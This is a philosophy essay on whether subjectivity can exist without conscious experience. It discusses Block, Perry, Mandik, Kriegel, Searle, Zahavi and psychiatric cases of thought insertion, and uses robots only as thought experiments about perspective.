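Block also cites neural evidence that activity in the visual areas can be strong and still lose the competition for access to a wider network that includes the front of the brain. His example is a patient called G.K., who has damage to the right side of his brain. When a picture appears on each side of a screen, G.K. reports only the one on the right. Yet if the picture on the left is a face, a visual area specialised for faces responds to it almost as strongly as when he reports seeing a face. On Block's hypothesis, such activity can be an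 experience even if it never reaches the wider network. This would explain why people experience more than they can report, and Block prefers the hypothesis because it makes the psychological and neural findings fit together, or mesh.

Critics reply that Sperling's subjects may have had a detailed experience of only about four letters, along with a general impression of letters filling the grid. The details of the other letters may have been stored unconsciously until the tone brought some of them to consciousness. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because both sides predict that subjects can name three letters from whichever row the tone indicates.

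Even if Block is right, the experiments fit his description better than Neisser's. Sperling's subjects said that they had *seen* the letters. They couldn't name them all, but they were aware in a general way of their visual experience, so theirs isn't a clear case of a subjective state without awareness. Block allows in the same article that anyone who has an experience is in some way aware of having it, though he leaves open how thin this awareness might be. G.K. is a closer match for the angry woman, because he denies seeing a face at all. But the claim that he experiences the face is plausible only with the rest of Block's argument, and someone who rejects that argument can say that the activity in G.K.'s visual cortex belongs to the cognitive unconscious.

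The argument also supports Neisser only if the states it concerns are experienced. If the uncued letters are in an unconscious store, as the critics say, then Sperling did not find any phenomenal states without access for Neisser to redescribe.

### Kriegel's objections

Kriegel thinks that a state is for its subject only if the subject is in some way aware of it. He objects that Neisser's position is unstable and changes the topic.

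The charge of instability is easiest to understand if we ask how the woman's anger was *for* her before she realised she was angry. If it was present to her, even dimly, then she seems to have had some awareness of it already, and Neisser is wrong to call it unconscious. If it wasn't present to her at all and merely influenced her behaviour, it's hard to see why he should call it subjective.

Neisser can answer this by separating self-reference from metacognition. The woman's anger referred to her in an identification-free way, so it was more than an event in her body, but she didn't represent herself as angry, which awareness would require. This position is coherent, but it depends on treating all awareness of one's states as metacognitive. Kriegel's side would say that an experience can include a dim awareness of itself without a separate thought about it.

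The other charge is that Neisser changes the topic, because people who ask about for-me-ness want to understand how an experience is present to someone, and he explains how a thought can refer to someone. He could reply with his own complaint that nobody has yet made clear what an explanation of subjectivity is supposed to explain. If inner awareness is one theory of the first-person point of view, a rival theory can leave it out without changing the topic, just as a chemist who denied that burning releases phlogiston was still talking about burning.

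That reply works if "subjectivity" means the first-person point of view, whatever that turns out to be. It works less well against someone like Levine, who introduces the word by pointing to the way a red case looks to him, not by offering a theory of that look that might turn out to be false. Neisser can show that another phenomenon is worth calling subjective and that people often confuse the two, but this doesn't show that what Levine means occurs without awareness.

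### Unconscious but felt

Even if Neisser has answered Kriegel completely, it doesn't follow that any subjective state is unexperienced, because Neisser says there is something it is like to have an unconscious emotion. On Block's usage, the woman's anger is then an experience that she doesn't know she is having. Many philosophers would reject this claim, since it contradicts the view that every experience involves awareness. But someone who holds the identity view could accept it and say that the anger is both subjective and felt, as their view predicts.

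Neisser's example of "unconscious" anger is easy to mistake for an example of the separation claim because "unconscious" sounds like a synonym of "unfelt". Calling the anger "unnoticed" would prevent this confusion.

He also claims that subjectivity, quality and awareness can each occur unconsciously. Awareness might be unconscious when, for example, a student skips an exam question because something in her has registered that she doesn't know the answer, although the thought never crosses her mind. This further claim seems more promising for the separation claim, since a state with subjectivity but no quality might well be unfelt.

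Even if subjectivity and quality can each occur unconsciously, that doesn't mean either can occur without the other. A tree can have leaves and roots when it isn't flowering, but it doesn't follow that it can have leaves without roots. The unconscious emotion doesn't show that subjectivity can occur without quality, because it has both. To show that, Neisser would need an example of a state that refers to its subject without identification and that there is nothing it is like to be in.

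The man watching the film may be in such a state just before he uncrosses his legs, if he doesn't feel the discomfort that moves him. The information about his legs passes the test of identification-freedom, and Evans would accept the judgment "my legs are crossed" as an example. But the control of posture looks like part of the cognitive unconscious, which Neisser contrasts with unconscious subjectivity. The woman's anger much more plausibly belongs to someone's point of view, but Neisser says she feels it.

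An intention might avoid this problem. A man in dreamless sleep still intends to visit his mother on Sunday. The intention is his own attitude, he would acknowledge it if someone woke him and asked, and he doesn't have to work out who is to do the visiting. It is also hard to believe that having the intention feels like anything to him while he sleeps. If a dormant intention is a subjective state, the separation claim is true. Someone who holds the identity view will probably reply that the intention is for the man only in the sense that he will have conscious thoughts about the visit when he wakes up, and that until then he has just the disposition to have them.

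## The view that subjectivity is a perspective built into a representation

The sleeping man's intention is about what *he* will do on Sunday, and much simpler states can also concern the system that has them. Some philosophers think that to have a point of view is to have states with perspectival content, such as "two metres ahead". If they are right, a state could be subjective because of what it represents, whether or not anyone feels it.

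### The messy shopper

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), John Perry describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket to tell the shopper with the torn sack that he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker each time Perry circled the counter, and he eventually realised that the torn sack was in his own cart. He stopped and straightened the sack.

It is hard to say what Perry had come to believe. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. If he had forgotten his own name, he might also have believed that John Perry was making a mess and gone on looking for John Perry. In another version, he sees his reflection in a mirror at the end of the aisle, points at it and correctly says, "He is making a mess." His belief is now about the right man, but it makes him walk faster to catch up with the man he sees. He stops only when he is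 ready to say "*I* am making a mess."

"I" is an indexical, a word that refers to different things depending on who uses it and when. Perry calls it essential here because if we replace it with any name or description, we no longer explain why he stopped. "Now" can be essential too. A professor may know all morning that a meeting starts at noon, but he gets up from his desk only when he thinks it starts now.

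Perry rejects the idea that he had discovered a private fact, which nobody else could grasp, though he admits that he has no conclusive argument against such facts. He instead distinguishes what someone believes from the state he is in when he believes it. All the shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are in the same belief state, and all of them will probably check their carts. But each believes something different, because each belief is about a different shopper.

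People can also believe the same thing by being in different states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) illustrates this with another of Perry's examples, in which a bear attacks one hiker while a second looks on. Both men believe that the bear is attacking the first hiker, but the first curls into a ball while the second runs for help.

David Lewis treated the perspective as part of what a person believes. He imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One throws down manna from the tallest mountain and the other throws thunderbolts from the coldest, but neither knows which god he is. Lewis concluded that they must lack some other kind of knowledge. On his account, the content of a belief is a property that the believer ascribes to himself, such as *living on the tallest mountain*. One can represent this content as the set of all triples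 ⟨world, time, individual⟩ in which the individual has the property in that world at that time. Two shoppers who each think "I am making a mess" therefore believe the same thing, even though one may be right and the other wrong.

### Two robots and a door

Suppose two robots of the same design face a closed door from opposite sides, each two metres away. Each has a distance sensor and a memory register, and both registers contain the same entry, "door two metres ahead". Each robot stops when it is half a metre from the door.

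The two entries are of the same type, but they have different truth conditions, because each is true if the door is two metres ahead of the robot that holds it. If an engineer unplugs the second robot's sensor and pushes that robot back a metre, its entry becomes false, while the identical entry in the first robot remains true. Perry would say that the robots are in the same state but represent different facts. Lewis would say that the entries have the same content, which is now true of only one robot.

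Neither robot needs a symbol for itself. The entry gives only a kind of object, a direction and a distance, and it concerns the robot because the sensor measures from wherever the robot is. This resembles the self-reference without identification that Neisser relies on.

Very little about the robots is private. The engineer can find out both distances with a tape measure, and she can read both registers. The type of state isn't private either, since both robots are in it and she could build a third. The only thing she can't do is represent the first robot's distance from the door by being in that type of state herself. If she stands in front of the door and thinks "door two metres ahead", her thought is about her own distance from it.

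Perry makes the same point about his own case. Anyone can believe that Perry is making a mess, and anyone can be in the state that goes with the sentence "I am making a mess". He adds, "But only I can have that belief by being in that state." He calls this a metaphysically benign form of limited accessibility. It is benign because it requires no hidden facts. Similarly, everyone can know who John Perry is, although only he can truly say "I am John Perry."

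If perspectival content is enough for subjectivity, both robots have subjective states. It is also easy to believe that neither feels anything, so in this sense of "subjective" the separation claim looks true. But the fact that the engineer can't occupy the robot's position doesn't show that anything is present to the robot. The robot has access to its entry only in the sense that the entry guides what it does, and the trained mouse needed about as much access to its lemon state to go to its bowl.

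### Points of view that others can share

Other philosophers have used indexicals to explain the subjectivity of experience itself. William Lycan, for example, compares introspection to the use of "my". Only I can refer to my leg by saying "my leg", and only I can pick out my experiences by introspecting them. Mandik (2001) objects in *Mental representation and the subjectivity of consciousness* that this account ties subjectivity to the individual, when subjectivity ought to concern a type of mind.

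Mandik argues from Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour vision but has never seen red. When she first sees red, she seems to learn what it is like. Mandik gives her a colleague, Cheri, who has seen red before. If Mary now knows what seeing red is like, she also knows what it is like for Cheri. If the two women were exact duplicates, each would know what it was like to be the other, even though each would still use "I" to refer to herself. Nagel had similarly written about bats that the point of view he had in mind was "not one accessible only to a single individual", because other bats could share it.

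Mandik's account would make the robots' way of representing doors the subjective part of the example, because that is their point of view. Only the first robot can use its entry to refer to itself, but both robots share this point of view, so it isn't private to one system. A system of a very different design might still be unable to adopt it.

Mandik models such points of view on pictures. Anyone who looks at a photograph of a face can tell whether the camera was in front or to the side, so the photograph represents the relation between the face and the viewpoint as well as the face itself. The viewpoint needn't be exact. A map can show Chicago from above without showing it from above any particular building, and a drawing of a type of car can show its front but not its back without depicting any particular car.

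Mandik extends this to the brain with a causal account of representation. A subject *S* has a perspectival representation *R* of a thing *X* if *R* has the function of varying with *X* and with relations *Z*₁ to *Z*ₙ that *S* bears to *X*. He offers this as a sufficient condition that may not be necessary. A neuron satisfies it if its function is to respond to light at a certain position relative to the retina. The robot's entry also satisfies it if a designer can give a state a function, as evolution can.

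Mandik describes an experiment by Howard Eichenbaum and colleagues that illustrates the difference between perspectival and non-perspectival content. The researchers trained rats to swim to a platform and then hid it under cloudy water. Rats with damage to the hippocampal system could still find the platform if they started from the same place as in training. When they started from a new place, they took much longer than healthy rats, and some never found it. One explanation is that the healthy rats could represent where the platform was in the pool, while the damaged rats could represent only where it was in relation to themselves.

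### "Too cold for me"

It is less obvious how a sensation of cold could have a perspective. Mandik finds an answer in the philosopher Kathleen Akins's work on the skin's warmth and cold receptors. If someone holds one hand in ice and the other in hot water, then puts both in a bucket of tepid water, the water feels hot to the chilled hand and much cooler to the heated one. Water that feels comfortable on the hands can feel shockingly cold on the head, because the ratio of warmth to cold receptors varies across the skin.

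According to Mandik, Akins argues that the temperature sense meets none of three conditions for representing temperature. Its receptors would have to respond in a constant way to a given temperature, their activity would have to preserve the order of higher and lower temperatures, and the sensory system would have to not embellish the information it receives.

A temperature sense may still be good at protecting the skin. Some parts of the body are easier to injure than others, and a sudden change can damage tissue even when the final temperature would be harmless. Akins calls such a sense "narcissistic" because its activity reflects how conditions affect the organism more than the conditions themselves.

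Akins concludes that the temperature sense doesn't represent anything. Mandik thinks it represents a relation between the temperature and the organism, so the content of a sensation is closer to "too cold for me" than to "five degrees Celsius". If Akins is right, his proposal fails, because a state with no content can't have perspectival content. Even if Mandik is right, the relation isn't private. A nurse with a thermometer can know that a bath is too hot for a baby without feeling it as the baby would.

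All of Mandik's examples of temperature perception are conscious sensations, so they can't show that perspectival content occurs without experience. The neurons that respond to light at a position relative to the retina are better evidence. Some of these neurons are in the retina, and Mandik later wrote that retinal states are not enough for consciousness on their own. If he is right about that, and right that these neurons have perspectival content, then a retinal state with no further effects in the brain has such content but is not an experience.

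### Contents that outsiders cannot fully share

In 2001 Mandik also hoped to explain why some facts seem knowable from only one type of viewpoint. He borrowed an example from Daniel Dennett in which two spies tear a Jell-O box in half so that each can identify the other by the matching piece. The torn edge is so complicated that, in practice, only the other half can detect its shape. Similarly, there might be a physical property that only human colour vision can detect. Mary then couldn't represent that property until she saw red, even though it was physical.

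Aaron Sloman and Ron Chrisley made a related argument in 2003 about the states inside a machine. Suppose a robot has a component that monitors the robot's processing and sorts the robot's states into categories without labels from a programmer. The categories depend on the component's design and on the states it has already sorted, so each category means roughly "like the states that *this* component has put here before". A robot with a different history could copy a category's label, but it wouldn't have quite the same concept.

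Sloman and Chrisley offered this as an account of qualia, not of subjectivity that falls short of qualia. They also meant it to explain why a suitably designed robot would be as puzzled about its qualia as people are about theirs. Someone who thinks that qualia involve more than self-made categories could treat the robot as a case of subjectivity without experience, but that isn't Sloman and Chrisley's conclusion.

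In *The Neurophilosophy of Subjectivity*, Mandik (2009) no longer defends his earlier account and argues against the subjectivity of consciousness. By "subjectivity" he now means that, for at least some experiences, one can know what they are like only by having had a relevantly similar one. He includes "relevantly similar" because Mary would hardly be surprised by a new shade of grey or her first seventeen-sided polygon. This is a claim about knowledge of experience, so the robots' entries are not subjective in this sense, whatever perspective they have.

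Mandik's misgivings about the earlier account begin with the Jell-O box. He can find his half by touch among the coins in his pocket, without using the other half. Someone who has never seen Mandik's half can think of it as the largest thing in his pocket last Wednesday. In the same way, a person who lacks Jones's senses can think of a property as the one that only Jones's senses detect, and an outsider could think of one of the robot's categories as whatever its sorting component puts under label 17.

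Mandik asks whether this is cheating. A man who can describe a taste only as "whatever Jones is tasting" seems to know very little about it. Mandik replies that one could lengthen the description, and he doesn't see why a long enough description couldn't represent everything that a picture or an experience does.

Mandik supports this reply with a prediction by Paul Churchland. According to Churchland's model of colour vision, tired cells in the visual system can produce afterimages in colours no surface has, such as a yellow as dark as black. Suppose two people have seen all the same ordinary colours but only one knows the model. Mandik thinks she will be less surprised by the dark yellow, and therefore already knew something about what seeing it is like. He concedes this doesn't show that people can have *all* such knowledge in advance. It may show even less than he thinks, since she may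 have expected a strange colour without knowing how it would look.

### The map in the shopping centre

One objection to this view is that if perspectival content were enough for subjectivity, maps and photographs would have subjective states. A shopping centre map marked "You are here" represents the shops in relation to a particular position, but nobody thinks the map has a point of view of its own. The same is true of the photographs on which Mandik modelled perspective.

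Mandik's definition requires a state to vary with the representing subject's relations to things, so it excludes the map board. If someone carries the board to the car park, its printed arrow still points to the same place outside the pharmacy. The arrow also isn't about the board, because "you" refers to whoever is reading.

The blue dot on a phone's map is a harder case, because it moves when the phone does. Perry's example suggests a further requirement, that a system use the state to guide its own behaviour. This would exclude the phone, whose dot guides its owner, and include the robots, since a robot's entry stops the robot itself. A critic could reply that the robot is only a map connected to wheels and brakes, which don't give it a subject.

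Metzinger, in *The subjectivity of subjective experience*, requires a more elaborate representation. He places the subjectivity of experience in a "phenomenal model of the intentionality relation" (PMIR), which is roughly a system's model of itself as directed at something, as when a woman experiences herself as looking at a door. "Door two metres ahead" doesn't represent the robot as looking at anything. A more sophisticated robot might represent itself that way, and its representation would be harder to dismiss as a map. But Metzinger's model is phenomenal, so it can't be an example of subjectivity without experience.

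In *Qualities, subjectivity and spatial extension*, Forti (2026) compares conscious perceivers with photodiodes, cameras, robots and self-driving cars. He argues that in these devices, first-person and third-person information differ only in what the information is about. For example, a self-driving car has information about its own speed and about a cyclist's speed, and there is no other important difference between the two.

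Forti thinks that consciousness has a different structure. People feel their bodies as extended in space, and the things they see appear within a space that overlaps the space around the body. Their view of the outside world therefore forms inside their experience of themselves. Forti bases this hypothesis largely on an analysis of how simple experiences seem.

A programmer could arguably copy this arrangement by placing a robot's map of the room inside a map of its body. Forti could answer that the robot would still have only what he calls point-like information, while the contents of consciousness extend in space. But he means extension as it appears in experience, so this answer implies that the robot would lack experience even if its maps had the right perspective.

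### Having a point of view and being something for someone

Schlicht (2011), in *Non-Conceptual Content and the Subjectivity of Consciousness*, argues that subjectivity doesn't depend on content. He distinguishes having a point of view from a state's being something for the person who has it. A woman's position in a corridor explains why she sees the front of a door and not the back, but not why her seeing the door is present to her. He is arguing against Robert Hanna, who attributes to Kant the view that an animal's perspective in space and time constitutes the subjective character of its experience.

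Schlicht's main counterexample is D.F., a patient whose brain damage has left her largely unable to recognise shapes by sight. She can't say how a slot is oriented, but when asked to post a card through it, she turns her hand to the correct angle. Her visual system seems to represent the slot's position in relation to her, yet on Schlicht's account she has no conscious experience of that representation. Schlicht gives a similar example of a blindsight patient who guesses correctly about a line.

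He argues for the much more general conclusion that no content can explain why a state is something for someone, since it seems plausible that *any* content can be either conscious or unconscious. He looks instead for a relation that a state may have or lack, and suggests integration into the person's overall conscious state.

The general premise is broader than the case of D.F. supports, since her case shows at most that one kind of perspectival content can be unconscious. The information that guides her hand may specify only the slot's angle, while someone with normal vision sees a dark slot in a pale disc at arm's length. Someone who thinks content explains experience could say that this richer content is always conscious.

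Michael Tye explains experience through content, but he also requires the content to be ready to affect beliefs and desires directly. Schlicht replies that this requirement concerns what a state does, not what it represents. D.F.'s state is also ready to affect her intentions, and Schlicht thinks it would be ad hoc to count only a state's effects on beliefs and desires.

Schlicht's objection is strong against anyone who uses perspectival content to explain for-me-ness, but D.F. can still serve as an example of the separation claim. He describes her as having a state that represents the slot from her position but that she doesn't experience. He wouldn't call the state subjective, because he reserves that word for what conscious experiences have in common. He could call it egocentric, a word that doesn't suggest that anything is present to her.

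We still have some reason to speak of a point of view here, because D.F.'s hand turns according to where the slot is in relation to *her*, just as Perry stopped because he realised that *he* was making the mess. But the robot also stops because of where the door is in relation to it. If this role in guiding behaviour makes D.F.'s state subjective, it makes the robot's entry subjective too.

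## The view that subjectivity is what makes a state conscious

Schlicht pointed out that a woman's position in a corridor doesn't explain why her seeing the door is present to her at all. Defenders of the identity view think that a state's being present to someone is the same thing as its being an experience. The robot's entry is present to nobody, so they would say it isn't subjective, no matter how reliably it stops the wheels.

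The identity view also implies that every experience is subjective. Some psychiatric patients describe experiences that don't seem to belong to anyone, and these may be counterexamples.

### What experiences have in common

In *Jaspers’ Dilemma*, Billon and Kriegel use two drinks to illustrate Levine's distinction between an experience's quality and its being *for* someone. Apple juice and a banana smoothie taste different and feel different in the mouth, but in both cases there is something it is like *for you* to drink them.

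Kriegel (2009), in *The Self-Representational Theory of Consciousness*, concludes that an experience's quality and its subjectivity explain different things. An experience of a blue sky is the particular experience it is because of its bluish quality, but it is an experience *at all* because it is for the person looking at the sky. No single quality can make states conscious, since qualities change from one experience to the next. If a person's states stopped being like anything for her, she would have no experiences.

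Two well-known thought experiments help to separate the quality of an experience from its subjective character. McClelland (2015), in *Can self-representationalism explain away the apparent irreducibility of consciousness?*, describes a "zombie", which is physically just like a person but which there is nothing it is like to be. He also describes a physical twin whose colour experiences are inverted, so that she might have a greenish experience when she looks at a tomato. The twin's experiences differ in quality from other people's, while the zombie lacks subjective character and has no experiences at all. Even someone who thinks neither creature is possible can see that they differ from an ordinary person in separate ways.

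Kriegel holds that subjective character relates to qualitative character roughly as being coloured relates to being red. Nothing can be red without being coloured, and nothing can be coloured without being some colour. In the same way, no experience could be bluish without being for someone, or be for someone without having some quality. McClelland contrasts this with "separatism", the view that subjective and qualitative character are distinct properties that normally occur together but could occur separately.

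All this depends on what "for" means. Guillot notes that writers on subjective character mean that experiences occur in subjects, that subjects are aware of their experiences, and that this awareness itself feels some way. The first claim alone would be too weak for the identity view, because the kidney's low-pressure state also occurs in the woman. If all three are included, Guillot thinks for-me-ness is just another name for phenomenal consciousness in general. That makes the identity view hard to deny, but it also invites the charge that the view is true by definition. Its defenders have more to offer if they can explain what makes a state "for" someone.

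### Kriegel's theory

Kriegel's explanation is that a conscious state represents itself. McClelland sets out his main argument, which, slightly reworded, is:

1. A conscious state is conscious because something represents it in a suitable way.
2. What represents it in this way is not a separate state.
3. Therefore, a conscious state is conscious because it suitably represents itself.

The first premise rests on the claim that a mental state is conscious only if its subject is aware of it. If a woman has been in a bad mood all afternoon without being at all aware of it, Kriegel would not call the mood conscious. He also holds that being aware of something involves representing it. Neisser rejects the awareness requirement because he thinks the mood could be for her even if she were not aware of it.

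The second premise is directed at higher-order theories such as David Rosenthal's. On Rosenthal's theory, a woman's visual state of seeing a cup is conscious because she also has a thought, normally an unconscious one, that she is seeing a cup. But she might have this thought when the visual state is missing. If the thought alone is enough for an experience, it is odd to say that it makes another state conscious, because there is no other state. If it isn't enough, Rosenthal has to explain why the missing visual state matters when everything seems the same to her.

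Higher-order theorists also have to explain why thinking about a visual state makes it conscious while thinking about a stone doesn't make the stone conscious. And many people who reflect on their experience say that seeing a cup and being aware of seeing it don't seem to be two things. Kriegel can answer all these objections. On his view, a state that represents itself can't lack a target, stones aren't conscious because they don't represent themselves, and seeing the cup and being aware of seeing it seem to be one state because they are.

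Kriegel requires a conscious state to represent itself "non-derivatively, specifically, and essentially". The first condition excludes the sentence "This sentence has five words", which represents itself only because readers give its words their meanings. The second excludes the thought that all thoughts are brain events, which represents itself only as one of a very large group. The third excludes thoughts that represent themselves by accident, as when a man thinks that the silliest thought anyone has had today will soon be forgotten, and that very thought happens to be the silliest.

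To explain how a brain state could represent itself, Kriegel suggests that a conscious state has two parts. One part represents something in the world, such as a cup, and the other represents the first part. He points out that we often represent a whole by representing a part of it, as when a photograph of a house shows only the front. By representing the first part, the second part indirectly represents the whole state, including itself. The two parts have to be integrated into a single state, because otherwise Kriegel's theory would be a higher-order theory.

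This mechanism makes the theory more concrete, but it also makes it easier to imagine a state that has the right structure and isn't felt. Suppose D.F.'s visual system records the angle of the slot and estimates how reliable that record is, and her hand turns more hesitantly when the estimate is low. The record represents the slot and the estimate represents the record, so on Kriegel's account of indirect representation the whole state represents itself. The estimate is about that particular record, and this is neither accidental nor dependent on a reader. But D.F. would presumably still say that she can't see how the slot is turned.

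I don't know of any evidence that D.F.'s brain contains a state like this, and the example isn't meant as a discovery about her.

But nothing in the description seems to require an experience. Kriegel could reply that the two parts aren't integrated in the right way. He would then have to say what the right way is, and integration would explain much of what he meant self-representation to explain.

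If self-representation can occur without experience, Kriegel's theory is false as it stands. The identity view could still be true, because a state's being for someone might consist in something other than self-representation.

### Awareness without representation

In *For-Me-Ness*, Kriegel and the philosopher Dan Zahavi claim that what-it-is-like-ness is, properly speaking, "what-it-is-like-for-me-ness". Both hold that every experience is for someone, but Zahavi, unlike Kriegel, denies that this is a matter of representation.

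A man running for a bus has his attention on the bus and isn't thinking about himself. If someone asks him afterwards what he was doing, he can say that he was watching the bus pull away, without working this out from evidence. Zahavi would say that he was already "pre-reflectively" aware of his experience before he turned his attention to it. According to Closer To Truth's *Zahavi’s Pre-Reflective For-Me-Ness*, Zahavi denies that an experience begins as a neutral event and later becomes the subject's own. On this view, being for the man is part of how the bus appears to him from the start.

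The disagreement between Zahavi and Kriegel is old. Franz Brentano thought that when someone hears a sound, the hearing has the sound as its primary object and itself as a secondary object. Billon and Kriegel count him as an early self-representationalist. Edmund Husserl thought that people are aware of their experiences as they live through them, without making those experiences into objects. Zahavi's view is closer to Husserl's.

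Levine also rejects representation here and appeals instead to acquaintance. A person can represent a snake that isn't there, but can be acquainted with something, such as a pain, only if it exists.

An unfelt state that represents itself would not count against Zahavi's or Levine's view, since neither thinks that self-representation makes a state conscious. But they say less than Kriegel about what does. Kriegel describes a structure that scientists could in principle look for in D.F.'s brain, whereas to find out whether her state has pre-reflective for-me-ness, we would apparently have to find out whether she experiences it. Zahavi's account is therefore unlikely to persuade someone who already suspects that subjective states can be unfelt.

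### Searle's connection principle

The sleeping man's intention to visit his mother poses a different problem for the identity view. It seems to be a real mental state, and his own, although he feels nothing. Searle explains such states in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) with his connection principle, which holds that an unconscious state is mental only if it could become conscious. The man's intention meets this condition because he could wake up and think about the visit. The growth of the fatty sheaths around his nerve fibres doesn't meet it, because although this growth affects how quickly he thinks, it isn't the kind of thing that could be one of his conscious thoughts.

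Searle argues for the principle from what he calls aspectual shape. People always think about things in one way rather than another. A man can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O, perhaps because he has never heard of H₂O, although the same liquid would satisfy both desires. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Every mental state that is about something has an aspectual shape.
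2. Facts about behaviour and neurons can't by themselves settle what that shape is.
3. While a state is unconscious, there is nothing to it except facts about neurons.
4. Therefore, an unconscious state has an aspectual shape only because it can cause a conscious state that has one.

One can resist the second premise. A man who wants water and thinks H₂O is a poison will refuse a bottle labelled "H₂O". Even if he never sees such a bottle, his brain might store information about "water" separately from information about "H₂O", with only the first connected to his thirst. These facts seem to explain why he wants water under one description and not the other. Searle would reply that these facts are only evidence of the desire's aspectual shape and do not constitute it. But someone who thinks the shape consists in how the brain stores and uses information has no reason to accept that reply without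 first assuming that only consciousness can determine the shape.

Unconscious states also seem to have their aspectual shapes while they are unconscious, which is another difficulty for Searle. The angry woman fails to return her sister's calls because she thinks of her sister as the person who slighted her, not as the person who taught her to swim. Thinking of her sister in this way seems to explain what she does now, while her anger is unconscious. Searle can say that the same brain state that could give her a conscious angry thought also stops her from calling. But he would still have to treat the slight as part of what she might later think, not as part of what is influencing her now.

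The phrase "could become conscious" is also unclear. Searle wants to include states that repression or brain damage keeps from consciousness, so he can't require that the person be able to bring them to mind in their present condition. But if it's enough that some possible change to the nervous system would make a state conscious, a surgeon might one day connect the woman's kidney to her brain so that she felt a drop in pressure. The kidney's state would then have been mental all along, which Searle doesn't want.

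Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that mental states need the *potential* for consciousness. Someone could say that this potential makes the sleeping man's intention subjective, in which case it would be a subjective state that he doesn't experience. Searle would say instead that while the man sleeps there is only a brain state that can cause subjective thoughts. His description is consistent with the identity view, but the connection principle alone doesn't show that the description is correct.

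### Subjects that come before consciousness

The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell and the philosopher Carolyn Dicey Jennings begin with the subject rather than with individual states. In *Consciousness needs a subject* (2025), they write that to be conscious is "to be an experiencing subject". They define being a subject by relations between the subject and the world, between the subject's parts, and through time, rather than by particular computations or biological materials. They add that artificial systems may well be able to have these relations.

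Closer To Truth's *Mitchell and Jennings’s Consciousness Needs a Subject* quotes them at more length. They say a subject has a point of view in the physical sense but is also a "locus of concern", with interests and a continuing life. A woman looking at a red tomato brings her memories, habits and plans to it, and Mitchell and Jennings think she experiences being herself seeing red. A description of only the red would leave out what most of her experience depends on.

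This gives the identity view a reason to exclude the robot at the door. The robot has a position, but nothing matters to it, including its own past and future. However, Mitchell and Jennings also hold that subjects with interests came before consciousness in evolution and are conceptually prior to it. If so, some living things may once have been subjects without having experiences. A simple organism that swam towards food would have had states that concerned its own interests, and one might reasonably call those states subjective.

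Mitchell and Jennings could answer that only an *experiencing* subject has subjective states. But then subjectivity requires experience in addition to the interests and relations that came first. Their account supports the claim that consciousness requires a subject better than it supports the claim that a subject's states must be conscious.

### Thoughts and pains that seem to be someone else's

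The most direct challenge to the claim that all experiences are subjective comes from psychiatry. Some people with schizophrenia report thought insertion, in which they have thoughts they say aren't theirs. Guillot quotes a patient who looked out at a garden and reported that the only thoughts in their mind were those of Eamonn Andrews, a television presenter. The patient said Andrews flashed his thoughts onto their mind like pictures on a screen.

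People with depersonalization have a less extreme but often more pervasive problem. They know their thoughts and sensations are their own, but those thoughts and sensations don't feel like theirs. One said that when part of her body hurt, it felt "as if it were somebody else's pain".

Billon and Kriegel base what they call the Alienation Argument on such reports. The patients can describe the thoughts and pains, so these appear to be conscious. The patients also say these thoughts and pains don't feel like their own, so they appear to lack subjectivity. If we should believe the patients, some experiences aren't subjective.

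The psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers saw the problem in 1913. He thought that every mental event carries a sense of "being mine", and at times he concluded that reports of inserted thoughts were incomprehensible. Billon and Kriegel don't think this response works, at least for depersonalization. These patients aren't delusional, and researchers have found that their general intelligence and planning abilities are normal. There is little reason to dismiss what they say about their experience when we would believe them about anything else.

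Some reports are easier to explain. A patient called F.B. no longer had the sense that one of her hands was hers. She said that it belonged to her niece, but that she herself felt touches on it. She didn't say that the *sensation* was her niece's. People can feel the ground at the tip of a walking stick without thinking the stick is part of them, so F.B. could have felt her own sensation in a hand that seemed to be someone else's.

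The most popular explanation of inserted thoughts is that patients don't feel they are producing them. Billon and Kriegel object that healthy people don't feel they produce all their thoughts either. A tune or a worry can come into someone's head uninvited and still seem to be her own. Patients' disagreement with the inserted thoughts is not enough to explain them either. A loving mother may have an obsessive thought about harming her child, and be horrified by it, without believing that someone else put it there.

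Billon and Kriegel offer two replies of their own. The first is that inserted thoughts have everything normal thoughts have, including subjectivity, plus a feeling of being alien. This reply fits thought insertion, since the patients complain about an unwelcome presence. Billon and Kriegel admit that it fits depersonalization less well, because those patients often say that something is *missing*.

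The other reply is that the alien state isn't an experience. Its proponents imagine that a mad neuroscientist has put a device in your brain that detects your unconscious attitudes and turns them into an inner voice. You meet a colleague and hear the voice say that you hate him. The hatred isn't an experience, although hearing the voice is. In the same way, a patient might be consciously aware of an inserted thought that has no felt character of its own. Some patients compare their inserted thoughts to pictures or pieces of information. A patient with depersonalization described trying to apply his consciousness "to this unconsciousness".

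This reply protects the claim that all experiences are subjective, but it may support the separation claim. If it is correct, the patient is aware of the inserted thought without inferring it, and nobody else is aware of it in that way. If private access is enough for subjectivity, the thought is subjective but not experienced, much like the state Block imagined in the superblindsighter. Billon and Kriegel could answer that the patient's access only *seems* immediate, because it depends on a second state that represents the thought. Defenders of the separation claim would then have to say whether access through a second state can be direct.

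### What the patients still have

Guillot has a simpler explanation of these cases. Billon and Kriegel describe a subjective experience as one that you experience *as yours*. Guillot calls this mineness, and for-me-ness doesn't require it. A woman can be aware of a table without being aware of herself looking at it. Guillot sees no reason why she couldn't also be aware of an experience without being aware of herself having it.

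On this account, a person with an inserted thought still has for-me-ness, because she can report the thought directly, as nobody else can. She also seems to have me-ness, or awareness of herself, since she continues to use the word "I" normally. She lacks only mineness, the sense that the thought is hers. Guillot suggests that in depersonalization both me-ness and mineness are missing and for-me-ness remains. Guillot finds further support in Cotard syndrome, the delusional form of depersonalization, in which patients may claim to be dead. Some avoid the word "I", and one patient called herself "Madam Zero" instead.

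Guillot claims that this account of each condition is coherent, not that she has shown it to be right. She also thinks ordinary experiences probably have all three. When a woman strokes a cat, feeling its fur seems to give her enough reason to judge that there is an experience, that she exists, and that the experience is hers. A superblindsighter, by contrast, would have to infer from his beliefs about his condition that something like a visual experience was occurring.

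This helps anyone who states the identity view in terms of for-me-ness. It helps Mitchell and Jennings less, because they think that people experience *being themselves* having an experience, and a person with depersonalization may not. Zahavi could try to restore the connection with his view that the most basic kind of self just is the for-me-ness of experience. Anyone aware of an experience would then already be aware of themselves. But as Guillot says, this is a substantial claim about what selves are, and Zahavi would need to argue for it separately.

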